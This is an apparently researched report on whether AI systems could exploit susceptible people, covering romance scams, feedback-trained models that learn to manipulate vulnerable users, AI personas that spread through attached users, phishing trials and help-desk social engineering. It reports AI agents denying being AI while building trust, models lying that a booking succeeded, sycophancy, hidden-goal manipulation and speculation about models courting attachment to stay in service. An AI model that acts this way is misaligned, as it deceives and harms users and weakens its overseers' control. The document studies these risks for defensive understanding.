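Only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about businesses, according to research cited by the FTC. Consumers reported losing just over $12 billion to fraud in 2024, but the agency estimated that, allowing for underreporting, they could have lost as much as $195.9 billion. For 2025, the Consumer Federation of America estimated losses to online scams and crimes at $148.2 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans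 Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

These estimates depend on guesses about people who never came forward. If people who lose more are more likely to complain, multiplying the reported losses by 20 would greatly overstate the total. In 2025, the GAO, which audits the US government, recommended work towards a government-wide estimate, but the FBI disagreed.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that scams caused losses of $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025 (Associated Press, *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech*, 2026). This covers East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand (Koroleva, *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*, 2026). UNODC's estimate for 2023, $18 billion to $37 billion (Fortune, 2024), covered only East and Southeast Asia, so part of the increase may come from counting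 more countries.

Even the lower figure for 2025 is more than many governments spend in a year. But it is what victims lost to a whole industry, and the criminals have to pay for staff, buildings, protection and money laundering out of it. A small actor would need much less. At the average reported loss to romance and confidence fraud, 25 victims would bring in $1 million.

### The people who send the messages

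At least 300,000 people work in scam operations across Southeast Asia, according to estimates that the UN human rights office considers credible. UN Geneva (2026) adds that 74% of the scam compounds are in the Mekong region and that traffickers have brought in people from 66 countries. JURIST's *UN calls human trafficking for cyber-scam operations a ‘wicked problem’* describes all 300,000 as forced to work, but Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026) says some scammers are willing, so the share who are forced is uncertain.

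OHCHR's *UN report details grave abuses against those trafficked into scam centres* (2026) describes workers who can't leave being tortured, sexually abused, held in solitary confinement and denied food. Gressel and colleagues heard of threats of violence for missing quotas and of inflated charges that trapped workers in debt, including one worker's charge for "breathing seaside air".

The researchers mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. About 87% worked on the Hook and the Line, following scripts and playbooks. The other 13% ran the division, carried out the Sinker, laundered the money and maintained the technology. If AI took over all the early conversation, such a division might need only about 40 people.

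A scam operation run by software would also be harder to raid, because it would be easier to move than one staffed by people. A crackdown in Myanmar in 2025 freed around 7,000 workers, as Dawn's *Asian scam centre crime gangs expanding worldwide* reported, but the UN found that the gangs quickly moved elsewhere. A newcomer also doesn't have to build everything itself. UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, says that syndicates increasingly sell fraud tools to others, and one trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a ready-made fake investment site cost a little over $200.

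### When a language model builds the trust

Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam insiders about AI between late 2024 and 2025, and all of them described using ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None reported an AI running the whole trust-building stage, let alone the whole scam. The main obstacle they mentioned was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. This may have changed since.

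In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893.3 million, according to Security Point Break. These complaints don't show how common AI is in scams, because victims can only mention AI they noticed.

The researchers ran a week-long trial on WhatsApp to find out whether a model could do the workers' job. Thirty-two people enrolled, mostly from a university community, and 22 finished. Each exchanged texts with an AI agent, running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and with a member of university staff who had received six hours of training. Participants believed that both were human. The agent and the staff member both followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic.

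On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten people (46%) complied when the AI asked, and about four (18%) when a human did. Participants also reported trusting the AI more and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. Some briefly suspected that it wasn't human, but nearly all of them accepted its denials. One participant described the conversations as almost addictive.

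A difference of about six people is weak evidence. The choice of apps may also explain part of the difference, because the AI recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle game. The human partners were also doing this as part of their ordinary jobs, while real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they fail.

The 46% also doesn't measure what share of the public would fall for an AI-run scam. Installing a free app is a much smaller request than handing over savings. The researchers had also asked participants to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a scammer loses many targets in the first few messages. The trial is better evidence that an AI can build trust with people who are already talking to it, which is the most labour-intensive part of the scheme.

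Existing safeguards did little to stop this. When the researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the agent's instructions and asked them whether they were AIs, none ever admitted it. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers also tested three content filters on 250 artificial conversations that covered the Hook and the Line. A friendly chat in which nobody has yet mentioned money gives a filter very little to detect, and none of the filters identified any of these conversations as a scam, although one, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of conversations from tax scams.

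Insiders still considered the Sinker too important to automate. It involves calming a frightened victim, running the fake platform and moving the money before a bank can stop it. An AI working for itself would have to do all of this or find people to do it, including money mules, who pass stolen money through their own accounts.

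## Whether AI systems single out susceptible users

Scam workers ask strangers about their jobs, families and savings because their bosses have told them whom to look for. A language model could learn to sort people similarly without being told to, if its training rewarded it for treating some people differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this possibility in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

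### Learning to target 2% of users

Chatbot companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. These ratings are attractive training data because they are free and reflect what customers like, but some users approve of answers that harm them. Williams and colleagues call a user "gameable" if a chatbot can get good ratings from that person by behaving harmfully.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had it talk to simulated users. In most of the experiments, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the model to imitate the first group and avoid the second. They repeated this process until the ratings stopped rising.

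At first, every simulated user was gameable. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell the user that the booking had gone through. One user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The model compared this to a temporary loan and advised her on avoiding notice. It was encouraging an insider to misuse her access, but she had brought up the idea herself. The model was rewarded only for giving an answer she would like, and did not gain the drugs or the money.

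The researchers then made most of the simulated users resistant, in the therapy-style conversations only. Each user came with a short background, like the notes a chatbot's memory keeps about someone. It implied that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice.

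Such a small minority is enough because each conversation gets its own rating. A model that can tell users apart can misbehave with the 2% without lowering its ratings from the other 98%. In Herley's terms, it can pursue the viable targets while avoiding the losses from failed attempts.

The model could single out gameable users without being told they were gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and resistant users, the only clue was that gameable users liked red and resistant users liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes described people as gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" made it more careful. Any trait that correlates with susceptibility could therefore serve as a cue, including one that a human reviewer would never think to check.

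The model was worse at singling out gameable users in another version, where gameable and resistant users began with identical messages and it could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with resistant ones. If the same rates held in a population with 2% gameable users, about 93% of the harmful conversations would be with resistant users. Those users would give bad ratings, so further training would probably make the model more cautious. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the rates to depend on how common gameable users are.

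### Why ordinary tests missed it

The researchers ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the trained models. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original, but the test questions are general and lack the personal details that set off the harmful behaviour. A random sample of 100 of the therapy conversations would have had an 87% chance of including at least one gameable user, but only the developer has the training conversations.

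Two attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved scores on the safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and started talking users out of booking.

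The experiment has serious limits. The users were simulated, the main model was small even in 2024, and the reward favoured exactly the behaviour that emerged. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful, but the researchers tested them only with users who were all gameable. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and didn't produce more harm than training on shorter ones. To get useful help from a person, an AI would probably need to plan over much longer periods.

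In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company later said it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests. The model was sycophantic towards users in general, and OpenAI reported no sign that it had learned to single out vulnerable ones.

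### When a company supplies the goal

Later work has tested models that nobody had trained to exploit people. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's customer assistant, with a goal hidden from the customer. In one example, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the airline instructed it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

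The researchers built 540 everyday choices of this kind. They found which option each model preferred, then instructed it to promote the other. Across the nine open models, the share of replies promoting that other option rose from 13.9% to 54.1%. Fourteen of the 15 models followed the company's goal. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, promoted the instructed option in at most 2.1% of replies however the researchers worded the instruction, so this behaviour isn't inevitable in a capable model.

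To measure targeting, the researchers wrote pairs of customer messages that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." They then checked how often the model used that sentence as a reason to do what the company wanted. In the open models, the hidden goal increased this rate by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who weren't, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones.

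Two other vulnerabilities gave different results. Models exploited a customer's lack of knowledge slightly less often than a customer's expertise, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. Loneliness, by contrast, is near the top of the romance scammers' list. The models seem to have used whatever would make a plausible argument, and it is easier to base one on a customer's lack of money than on a lack of company.

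The assistants also didn't choose whom to pursue. They had the same goal with every customer and changed the argument to suit each one. The researchers judged written replies to invented customers, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would have taken the voucher.

Conversations with real users are harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with Claude were more likely to risk distorting users' beliefs, values or actions when the users were vulnerable, dependent on Claude or attached to it. Among conversations with at least a moderate risk, signs of actual distortion were also more common, especially when users were attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. But this could be because such users ask for more reassurance, rather than because Claude treats them differently.

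Vulnerable people can also fare worse when a model treats everyone alike. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), AI judges given no information about the user rated chatbots' advice on health and money 5 out of 7 for safety. When told that the user was highly vulnerable, they rated the advice 3. A higher rate of harm among susceptible people is therefore weak evidence that a model has singled them out.

### Real people and a model told to manipulate

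The largest of these studies with human participants is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in March 2026. It includes nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About a third of them read cards arguing for one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. For half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the rest, they gave it the goal without suggesting those techniques and told it not to deceive anyone.

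In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative technique when it had instructions to use them, and 8.8% did when it had only the goal. The extra manipulation made little difference to what people did:

| Action | Told to manipulate | Given only a goal | Cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed to sign a petition (policy) | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated part of their bonus (policy) | 15% | 15% | 12% |
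| Invested an extra bonus (finance) | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Gave up bonus money for a supplement (health) | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The differences between the AI and the cards were statistically significant for petitions and investments, but not for donations or supplements. The model's largest effects were on beliefs about finance. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 65% switched when the model had instructions to manipulate them, 62% when it had only the goal, and 35% after reading the cards.

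On policy, far fewer people gave money than agreed to sign a petition. But this was also true after people read the cards, so most of the difference was not due to the AI. In finance, people were three times as likely to invest their bonus as to ask for a meeting with a financial adviser. Apparently, people can be more willing to accept a request that involves money than one that doesn't if they expect a profit.

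The study covers susceptible individuals in much less detail. The researchers asked participants about their familiarity with AI, and those in the finance experiments about their financial knowledge and attitude to risk. But the main comparisons are between conditions, topics and countries. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so susceptibility varies between populations. These differences don't show whether a few people within each country accounted for most of the effect. The model also couldn't choose its participants, and the researchers leave highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people to future work.

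People's susceptibility also depends on what they know about the speaker. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden goal. Some used an interface that pointed out the model's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's goal than those of people without the warnings. This is also an average, so it doesn't show whether the warnings helped the most trusting users. A real interface would also have to detect manipulation reliably. Detectors trained by Jiang and colleagues told exploitative sales pitches from others 79% of the time, but did worse with kinds of vulnerability that weren't in their training data.

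### What attached users have done

None of these experiments tested whether people would act on an AI's behalf. The best-known case of users acting to an AI's apparent benefit is the campaign to bring back GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with almost no warning. Users protested on Reddit and other sites. Some had lost what they regarded as a friend or partner, while others preferred the older model's writing or had built their work around it. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would regain access to GPT-4o, and they did within a week.

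There is no good evidence that GPT-4o was trying to bring about this result, although it would have suited an AI that wanted to stay in service. The users had an obvious reason of their own to complain, since a company had taken away something they liked and were paying for. If GPT-4o helped some of them write their complaints, it was doing what they asked, as it did when it helped people with other writing.

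The campaign also needed many people, because one devoted user with no position at OpenAI could have done very little. Thousands of annoyed customers threatened the company's income and reputation. OpenAI kept control throughout, and in February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again despite more protests.

People still have reason to worry, because if companies keep the models that users would miss most, they will tend to keep models that inspire attachment, even if no model has tried to inspire it. Training on users' ratings could also make models more likely to inspire attachment.

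In September 2025, Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI* on the forum LessWrong, after looking through hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She describes people who believed they had awakened a persona in their chatbot, most often GPT-4o. Many posted text that the persona had written. This included what Lopez calls "seeds", which are prompts that other people could give their own chatbots to bring out a similar persona, and "spores", which were meant to let a persona be revived later. Some users also posted manifestos for AI rights or passed messages between chatbots by copying them into Reddit threads.

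Lopez argues that the personas were persuading users to promote the AI's interests, including the creation of more personas. She considers most cases parasitic but some fairly harmless, and thinks psychosis was the exception. Mental illness, an interest in mysticism, and heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics seemed to be common among the users. This fits the idea of a susceptible minority, but she went looking for such cases, so her account can't show how common they are or what share of people with these traits would respond the same way. The users may also have selected themselves rather than been singled out by the chatbots. Like scam victims who answer an absurd email, they may have continued a conversation that most people would have dropped.

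It is also hard to tell from public posts whether the user or the chatbot initiated the spreading. A user who asks a chatbot whether it is secretly conscious, and responds eagerly when it plays along, may soon get a manifesto. People then share the texts they find most moving, and new users paste them into new chatbots. Texts can spread this way, as chain letters do, even if no chatbot is trying to spread them. Lopez's evidence is compatible with this explanation, but also with a model having picked up a tendency to promote its persona.

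Complete conversations would help to separate the two. If personas regularly asked users to spread them when the users had shown no interest in awakening anything, and kept asking after a refusal, the behaviour would be much harder to explain as playing along. It would be more worrying still if they asked more of people in useful positions than of everyone else. Lopez's account doesn't show this. The users mostly gave their personas time and posts on the internet, which took little sacrifice from an enthusiast and gave the personas no control over money or computers.

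## Phishing and the one employee who complies

Unlike the users in Lopez's account, an employee can give an outsider control over a computer, by mistake and in a few seconds, for instance by typing a work password into a fake login page. People in computer security often say that in a large organisation someone always clicks. Companies test their own staff with fake phishing emails, and the results are good evidence of whether this is true.

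### Does someone always click?

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a study of 14,733 employees at a large company that works in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months in 2019 and 2020, the company sent each of them eight fake phishing emails, such as parcel notices and requests to check a password. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails, and for 4.14% they did something dangerous, either submitting their login details or enabling macros (small programs inside an attached document). By the end, 32.1% of the employees had clicked at least once, and 25.4% had done something dangerous at least once.

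*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a study at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system that sent 19,789 staff about one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In the first month 9.7% of them clicked a link in the email, and by the end of the eighth month 56% had done so at least once.

The hospital used ten different emails. The least successful told people that their Outlook account had been suspended, and 1.8% of recipients clicked. A message about a shared document got 9%, one about a parking or traffic violation 19%, one about a new dress code 28% and one about a change to the vacation policy 31%. An email about enrolling for staff benefits got only 7.6%, even though its subject was similar to the vacation policy. So an organisation doesn't have a single click rate, and a fall from one test to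 the next may only mean that the second email was less convincing.

Even the weakest email fooled about 90 of its 4,931 recipients, so every fake email got at least one click at this hospital. But the security team had set its filters to let these emails through, and real attackers have to get past the filters. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), the hospital system receives about 30 million emails a month and its filter blocks half. Even if the filter were 99.9% successful, about 15,000 potentially malicious emails a month could still reach staff.

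Typical click rates may be lower than in either trial. The 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* from the telecoms company Verizon gives a median click rate of 1.4% for simulated phishing emails and 2% for simulations by phone or text message, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. The 2% figure comes from only 35 campaigns. Both rates are for single simulations, so they don't show how many people would click over a year.

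If each person independently had a 1.4% chance of clicking, an email to 500 employees would get at least one click more than 99.9% of the time. An email to a particular team of 20 would get at least one only about 25% of the time. The saying is therefore right about large organisations, but an attacker who needs someone from a small group in useful positions can easily fail.

### The same people or different ones?

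The trials also give some idea of whether susceptibility to phishing is a fixed trait or depends on the moment. Even if everyone were equally likely to click and each decision were independent, chance alone would produce some repeat clickers. Staff at UC San Diego Health clicked on about 12.7% of the emails. The table compares the results with those expected if every employee had received eight emails and had a 12.7% chance of clicking on each.

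| Clicked on at least | Actual share of staff | Share expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One email | 56% | 66% |
| Two emails | 25.9% | 27% |
| Three emails | 9.8% | 7% |
| Four emails | 3.5% | 1.2% |

Fewer people clicked at all than expected by chance, but about three times as many as expected clicked on four or more emails. So some people are more susceptible than others, or perhaps just read more of their email. But the difference is smaller than talk of a few hopeless employees suggests, since hundreds of people avoided the first seven emails and then clicked on the eighth.

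The same calculation predicts that 37% of employees at the company Lain and colleagues studied would click at least once and 7.2% at least twice. The actual figures were 32.1% and 9.8%. But the company had randomly chosen two thirds of the employees to see a warning above the fake emails, and they clicked much less. Allowing for the warnings raises the expected share of repeat clickers to 8.3%, so some of the apparent gullibility was due to not seeing a warning.

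Some people are probably consistently more susceptible to phishing than others. Ho and colleagues describe earlier research in which William Gordon and others studied employees of an American healthcare system who had failed at least five phishing tests in two years. After intensive mandatory training, these employees still failed tests more often than their coworkers.

In phishing, the susceptible minority can become a majority if an attacker keeps trying. Romance scams are different, because most people presumably would never send a stranger their savings, however many times they were asked. Clicking on a message about holidays is a small request that looks like part of the job.

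The employees most likely to click on a phishing email may not be the most useful to an attacker. In the study by Lain and colleagues, employees who mainly used one specialised program, such as shop workers at a till, fell for more phishing emails than office workers. People aged 18 and 19 were also especially likely to click. But the office group combined IT staff with people in marketing and accounting, so the results don't include a separate click rate for administrators.

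### Training, warnings and reports

Companies commonly respond to a click by showing the employee a page about how to recognise phishing. Lain and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning half the employees to see such a page whenever they fell for a fake email. That half clicked on 6.1% of the fake emails and the other half on 5.2%, so the training apparently made people slightly more likely to click. The page may have given employees false confidence, since 43% of those who remembered it said in a questionnaire that seeing it had made them feel safe.

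At UC San Diego Health, trained groups had an average failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group. How recently someone had completed the compulsory annual security course made no significant difference. When employees were shown training material after a click, more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Staff who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who started one without finishing, but people who finish may be more careful anyway.

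Lain and others then ran a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024). As Ho and colleagues summarise it, training brought small improvements, but people did just as well after an email that only warned them of consequences for failing again, so the useful part of training may be the reminder that phishing exists.

Warnings on the emails themselves did much more to reduce clicks. In the study by Lain and colleagues, employees who saw no warning clicked on about 10% of the fake emails, while those who saw one clicked on about 3.5%. A short warning worked about as well as one that listed the suspicious features. The test favoured the warnings because they appeared only on fake phishing emails, and people might start ignoring them if they also appeared on many genuine ones.

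Employees can also protect each other by reporting suspicious emails. In the same study they reported about 9.4% of the fake emails and didn't tire of doing so over the 15 months. Roughly a tenth of the reports arrived within five minutes, and 30 to 40% within half an hour, which could let a company block an email before everyone has read it. People who had just fallen for an email rarely reported it. Among those who didn't see the training page, only 6% did so straight after doing something dangerous.

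Ho and colleagues didn't measure how often people reported phishing. According to DomainTools, an internet security company, Verizon's 2025 report gave a usual reporting rate of 5%, and about 21% among people with recent training. So training may do more to make people report phishing than to stop them falling for it. But Verizon's comparison wasn't randomised, so the recently trained people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

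### When AI writes the emails

The emails in these studies were mostly generic ones that a company could send to its whole staff. Spear phishing, in which an attacker writes to each person individually, should succeed more often, but it used to take a lot of work. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues built a tool that collected information about each target, profiled their vulnerabilities and wrote them a personal email.

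In a 2024 phishing trial, researchers divided 101 participants into four groups. Of those who received generic phishing emails, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% when a person helped the AI. With roughly 25 people in a group, 54% is only 13 or 14 people, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 73%. The trial suggests that AI had caught up with experts at this task by 2024. Because the 12% rate was for generic emails, the trial doesn't show that AI emails are four or five times as persuasive as human ones.

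The following year, Heiding worked with the news agency Reuters to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 senior volunteers. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that the emails compromised 11% of them, or about 12 people. Heiding and Lermen had also tried to get six leading models to help with attacks, and several models' safeguards failed almost completely against some methods. The two trials used different emails and different kinds of participants, so the lower figure doesn't show that older people are harder to fool. The 11% is also well within the range that the hospital system got from ordinary templates.

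Evidence from 2026 shows more about how attackers use AI than about how often people fall for the attacks. *2026 DBIR AI as Catalyst*, a blog post by jcmunera, reports that Verizon and Anthropic studied 793 malicious Claude users whom Anthropic had taken action against. Phishing accounted for 44% of the AI-assisted methods of getting into a system, according to NINJIO, a security training company. The data cover only attackers whom one company caught, and asking for help with phishing doesn't mean the phishing succeeded.

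AI can also help detect the phishing emails that AI writes. In the 2024 trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well above 90% at recognising phishing, with few false alarms, and caught several emails that people had thought harmless. If companies use such models to block emails or add warnings to them, better phishing need not lead to more clicks. But attackers can also test their emails against a detector and revise them until they pass.

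### From a click to a breach

After an employee clicks a phishing link, the attack usually succeeds only if the employee enters a password, the attacker logs in with it, and the account gives access to something valuable. Sometimes a link or an attachment installs harmful software instead, and the attacker may not need the password.

At the company that Lain and colleagues studied, 73% of recorded clicks led to a dangerous action. The true share is lower, because the company couldn't tell when someone opened an attachment without enabling macros and so missed some harmless clicks. It also didn't check whether the passwords were real, so a few employees may have deliberately entered fake ones. Still, most people who followed a link to a fake login page probably entered their real passwords.

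A stolen password may not be enough to log in, because many organisations also require a code or an approval on the employee's phone (multifactor authentication). But a fake website can also ask for the code and pass it on to the real one. Attackers also send people repeated login requests, hoping they will approve one. DomainTools notes that this tactic appeared in 14% of the social engineering incidents in Verizon's 2025 report.

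Phishing-resistant login protects even an employee who doesn't notice that a site is fake. One form is a small hardware key whose response works only for the website where the employee registered it, so a fake site can't use that response to log in to the real one. A password manager that fills in passwords only at the correct address gives similar protection, unless the employee copies the password out by hand. Ho and colleagues think such measures are probably a better investment than training, although they can be awkward to use and protect against only certain kinds of phishing. A hardware key won't help much if malware is already running on a computer where the employee has logged in.

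Limited permissions reduce what an attacker gets from each account. A shop worker's account may open the till software and little else, while an administrator's may control every computer in the company. This is presumably why 66% of the social engineering attacks in Palo Alto Networks' *Social Engineering on the Rise* were aimed at accounts with special privileges. An attacker can still use an ordinary account to write to colleagues from a genuine address or to look for a flaw that gives him wider access.

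Suppose a company sends one fake email to 1,000 employees who behave like those in the study by Lain and colleagues, and every dangerous action reveals a password. With weak protection, every revealed password works and one account in ten has the access an attacker would need. With strong protection, phishing-resistant login covers 95% of accounts and only one account in 100 has that access. The numbers of clicks and passwords are based on the study, and the other numbers are invented.

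| Expected number | Weak protection | Strong protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees who click | 57 | 57 |
| Employees who give away a password | 41 | 41 |
| Accounts an attacker could enter | 41 | 2 |
| Accounts with the necessary access | 4 | 0.02 |
| Chance of at least one such account | 98% | 2% |

In both cases someone will almost certainly click, but the chance of a serious breach falls from 98% to 2%. The attacker can raise the 2% by sending more emails, but only up to a point. In the well-protected company, only ten accounts have the access he needs. If all ten use phishing-resistant login, he can't get into any of them with stolen passwords, even if he collects everybody's.

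Many organisations are much less well protected than this. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) found that only 23% of companies that supply services to others had fully fixed missing or badly configured multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts. It took almost eight months for half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions it found to be fixed.

Real phishing also shows that most mistakes can't lead to disaster. Over about five months, employees at the company that Lain and colleagues studied reported emails that exposed 252 real phishing campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails. If employees had fallen for these at the same 4.14% rate as for the fake ones, they would have made about 1,200 dangerous mistakes, or around eight a day. The real emails may have been less convincing, and the researchers didn't measure breaches. But a company could hardly keep operating if eight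 mistakes a day each gave an attacker control of its systems.

In Verizon's 2026 data, 16% of breaches began with phishing, compared with 31% that began with software flaws. These shares don't show how likely a phishing attempt is to succeed, because they leave out the attempts that failed. Attackers also don't make money from every breach. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files or threatens to publish them unless the victim pays, featured in 48% of breaches, and 69% of its victims refused to pay. The median payment was $139,875, which is a lot of money for a small group of criminals but would contribute little to an attempt to take over the world.

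The figures are more worrying for a company where one ordinary employee's password gives access to everything, or where somebody can be persuaded to turn off the protection. Phishing-resistant login doesn't help if an attacker can get a new security key by phoning the help desk and pretending to have lost one.

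## Help-desk deception and bribed insiders in major intrusions

Companies with strong login rules still need a way round them, because employees forget passwords, lose phones and break security keys. The help desk usually lets them back in by setting a new password or registering a new phone. A fairly junior help-desk worker may therefore be able to undo all the protection on an administrator's account during one phone call.

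A help-desk agent can't easily tell a fraudster from an employee, because both call to say they can't log in. In a large company the agent has probably never met the caller, and may work for a contractor in another country. Criminals can often buy the answers to security questions, such as a date of birth or an employee number. Companies tend to judge help desks by how quickly they answer calls and fix problems. An agent may get a complaint the same afternoon for keeping a real director waiting, but may not hear for days about having believed a fraudster. *Inside the Scattered Spider Playbook* (Imber, 2026) describes how attackers exploit routine help-desk resets, though Imber writes for a company that sells password security software.

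None of this requires an unusually gullible agent, because a caller who wants a reset is asking for something the agent does all day.

Attackers also do the reverse, phoning ordinary employees and claiming to be the help desk. This gives them many more people to try, but most of those people have less access.

### Twitter in July 2020

On 15 July 2020, hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and other famous people and promised to double any bitcoin that readers sent. *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release* (Cooley, 2020) summarises the findings of an investigation by the New York State Department of Financial Services. The hackers had phoned Twitter employees, claimed to work in its IT department, and persuaded four of them to type their login details into a fake website. The hackers entered the details on the real site at the same time, and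 some employees approved the login request that Twitter's system then sent them.

According to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020), not all the employees the hackers first approached could use the account-management tools. The hackers used these employees' logins to learn about Twitter's internal processes, which helped them deceive colleagues who did have the tools. So an employee without the access an attacker needs can still help the attacker reach someone who has it.

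The tools let the hackers reset other people's passwords. The hackers targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the data of seven. This took little technical skill, because Twitter had built the tools to give its staff this control. The department called the hackers "unsophisticated", according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York DFS Calls for Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2020). The department also found that Twitter had inadequate access controls and no chief information security officer at the time, so the same calls might have yielded less at a better-run company.

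The hackers took just over $118,000 from the public, or about $2,600 for each account they tweeted from. They would have made more if cryptocurrency companies hadn't blocked thousands of payments. They also sold access to some accounts. One buyer, Joseph O'Connor, agreed to pay $10,000 for one account, according to the IRS's *U.K. citizen sentenced to five years for cybercrime offenses* (2023).

This was a tiny return on control over accounts with millions of followers. The hackers could have posted a false announcement from a company's chief executive, or from Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, whose account they had also taken. But it isn't clear how much lasting influence this would have given them. When hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013 to report explosions at the White House, American share prices fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes. Someone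 betting on the fall could have made a lot of money, but the public soon learned that the report was false. The private messages might have been more valuable, since an attacker could use them for blackmail long after losing access.

Twitter noticed the takeovers the same day and locked many accounts. Sixteen days later, prosecutors announced charges against three people, after investigators identified two of the hackers by tracing bitcoin payments, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Three Individuals Charged For Alleged Roles In Twitter Hack*. One of the three was a Florida minor whom state prosecutors called the "mastermind", as Axios reported in *3 people charged in Twitter bitcoin hack* (2020). Spanish police arrested O'Connor a year later, and an American judge sentenced him to five years in prison in 2023. His sentence also covered other crimes, including a theft of cryptocurrency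 worth about $794,000, nearly seven times what the Twitter scam made.

### Two casino companies and Scattered Spider

A cybersecurity firm coined the name Scattered Spider for a set of mostly young, English-speaking hackers known for this kind of deception. British prosecutors regard it as more a pattern of behaviour than a defined group (Geo News, *'Scattered Spider' hackers jailed for London transport cyberattack*, 2026). American prosecutors allege that its members carried out 120 intrusions involving 47 US organisations between May 2022 and September 2025, and that victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms (Krebs, *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*, 2026).

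Security researchers linked Scattered Spider to attacks on Caesars Entertainment and MGM Resorts in 2023. At Caesars, the attackers deceived an outsourced IT support company and copied the casino's loyalty programme database, according to Caesars Entertainment's *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing with the US financial regulator. The database included driving licence or social security numbers for many customers. The casinos and betting apps stayed open. Caesars said only that it had taken steps to ensure the attackers deleted the data, but that it couldn't guarantee they had. The Wall Street Journal reported that the attackers had demanded $30 million and received about half, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

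Caesars noticed the attack quickly but didn't get the attackers out before they copied its data. They entered its network on 18 August and began copying data around 23 August, according to a notice from the Maine Attorney General. Caesars had identified suspicious activity on 19 August, according to its *Notice of Data Security Incident* to Maryland's attorney general, which gave it about four days' warning before the copying began.

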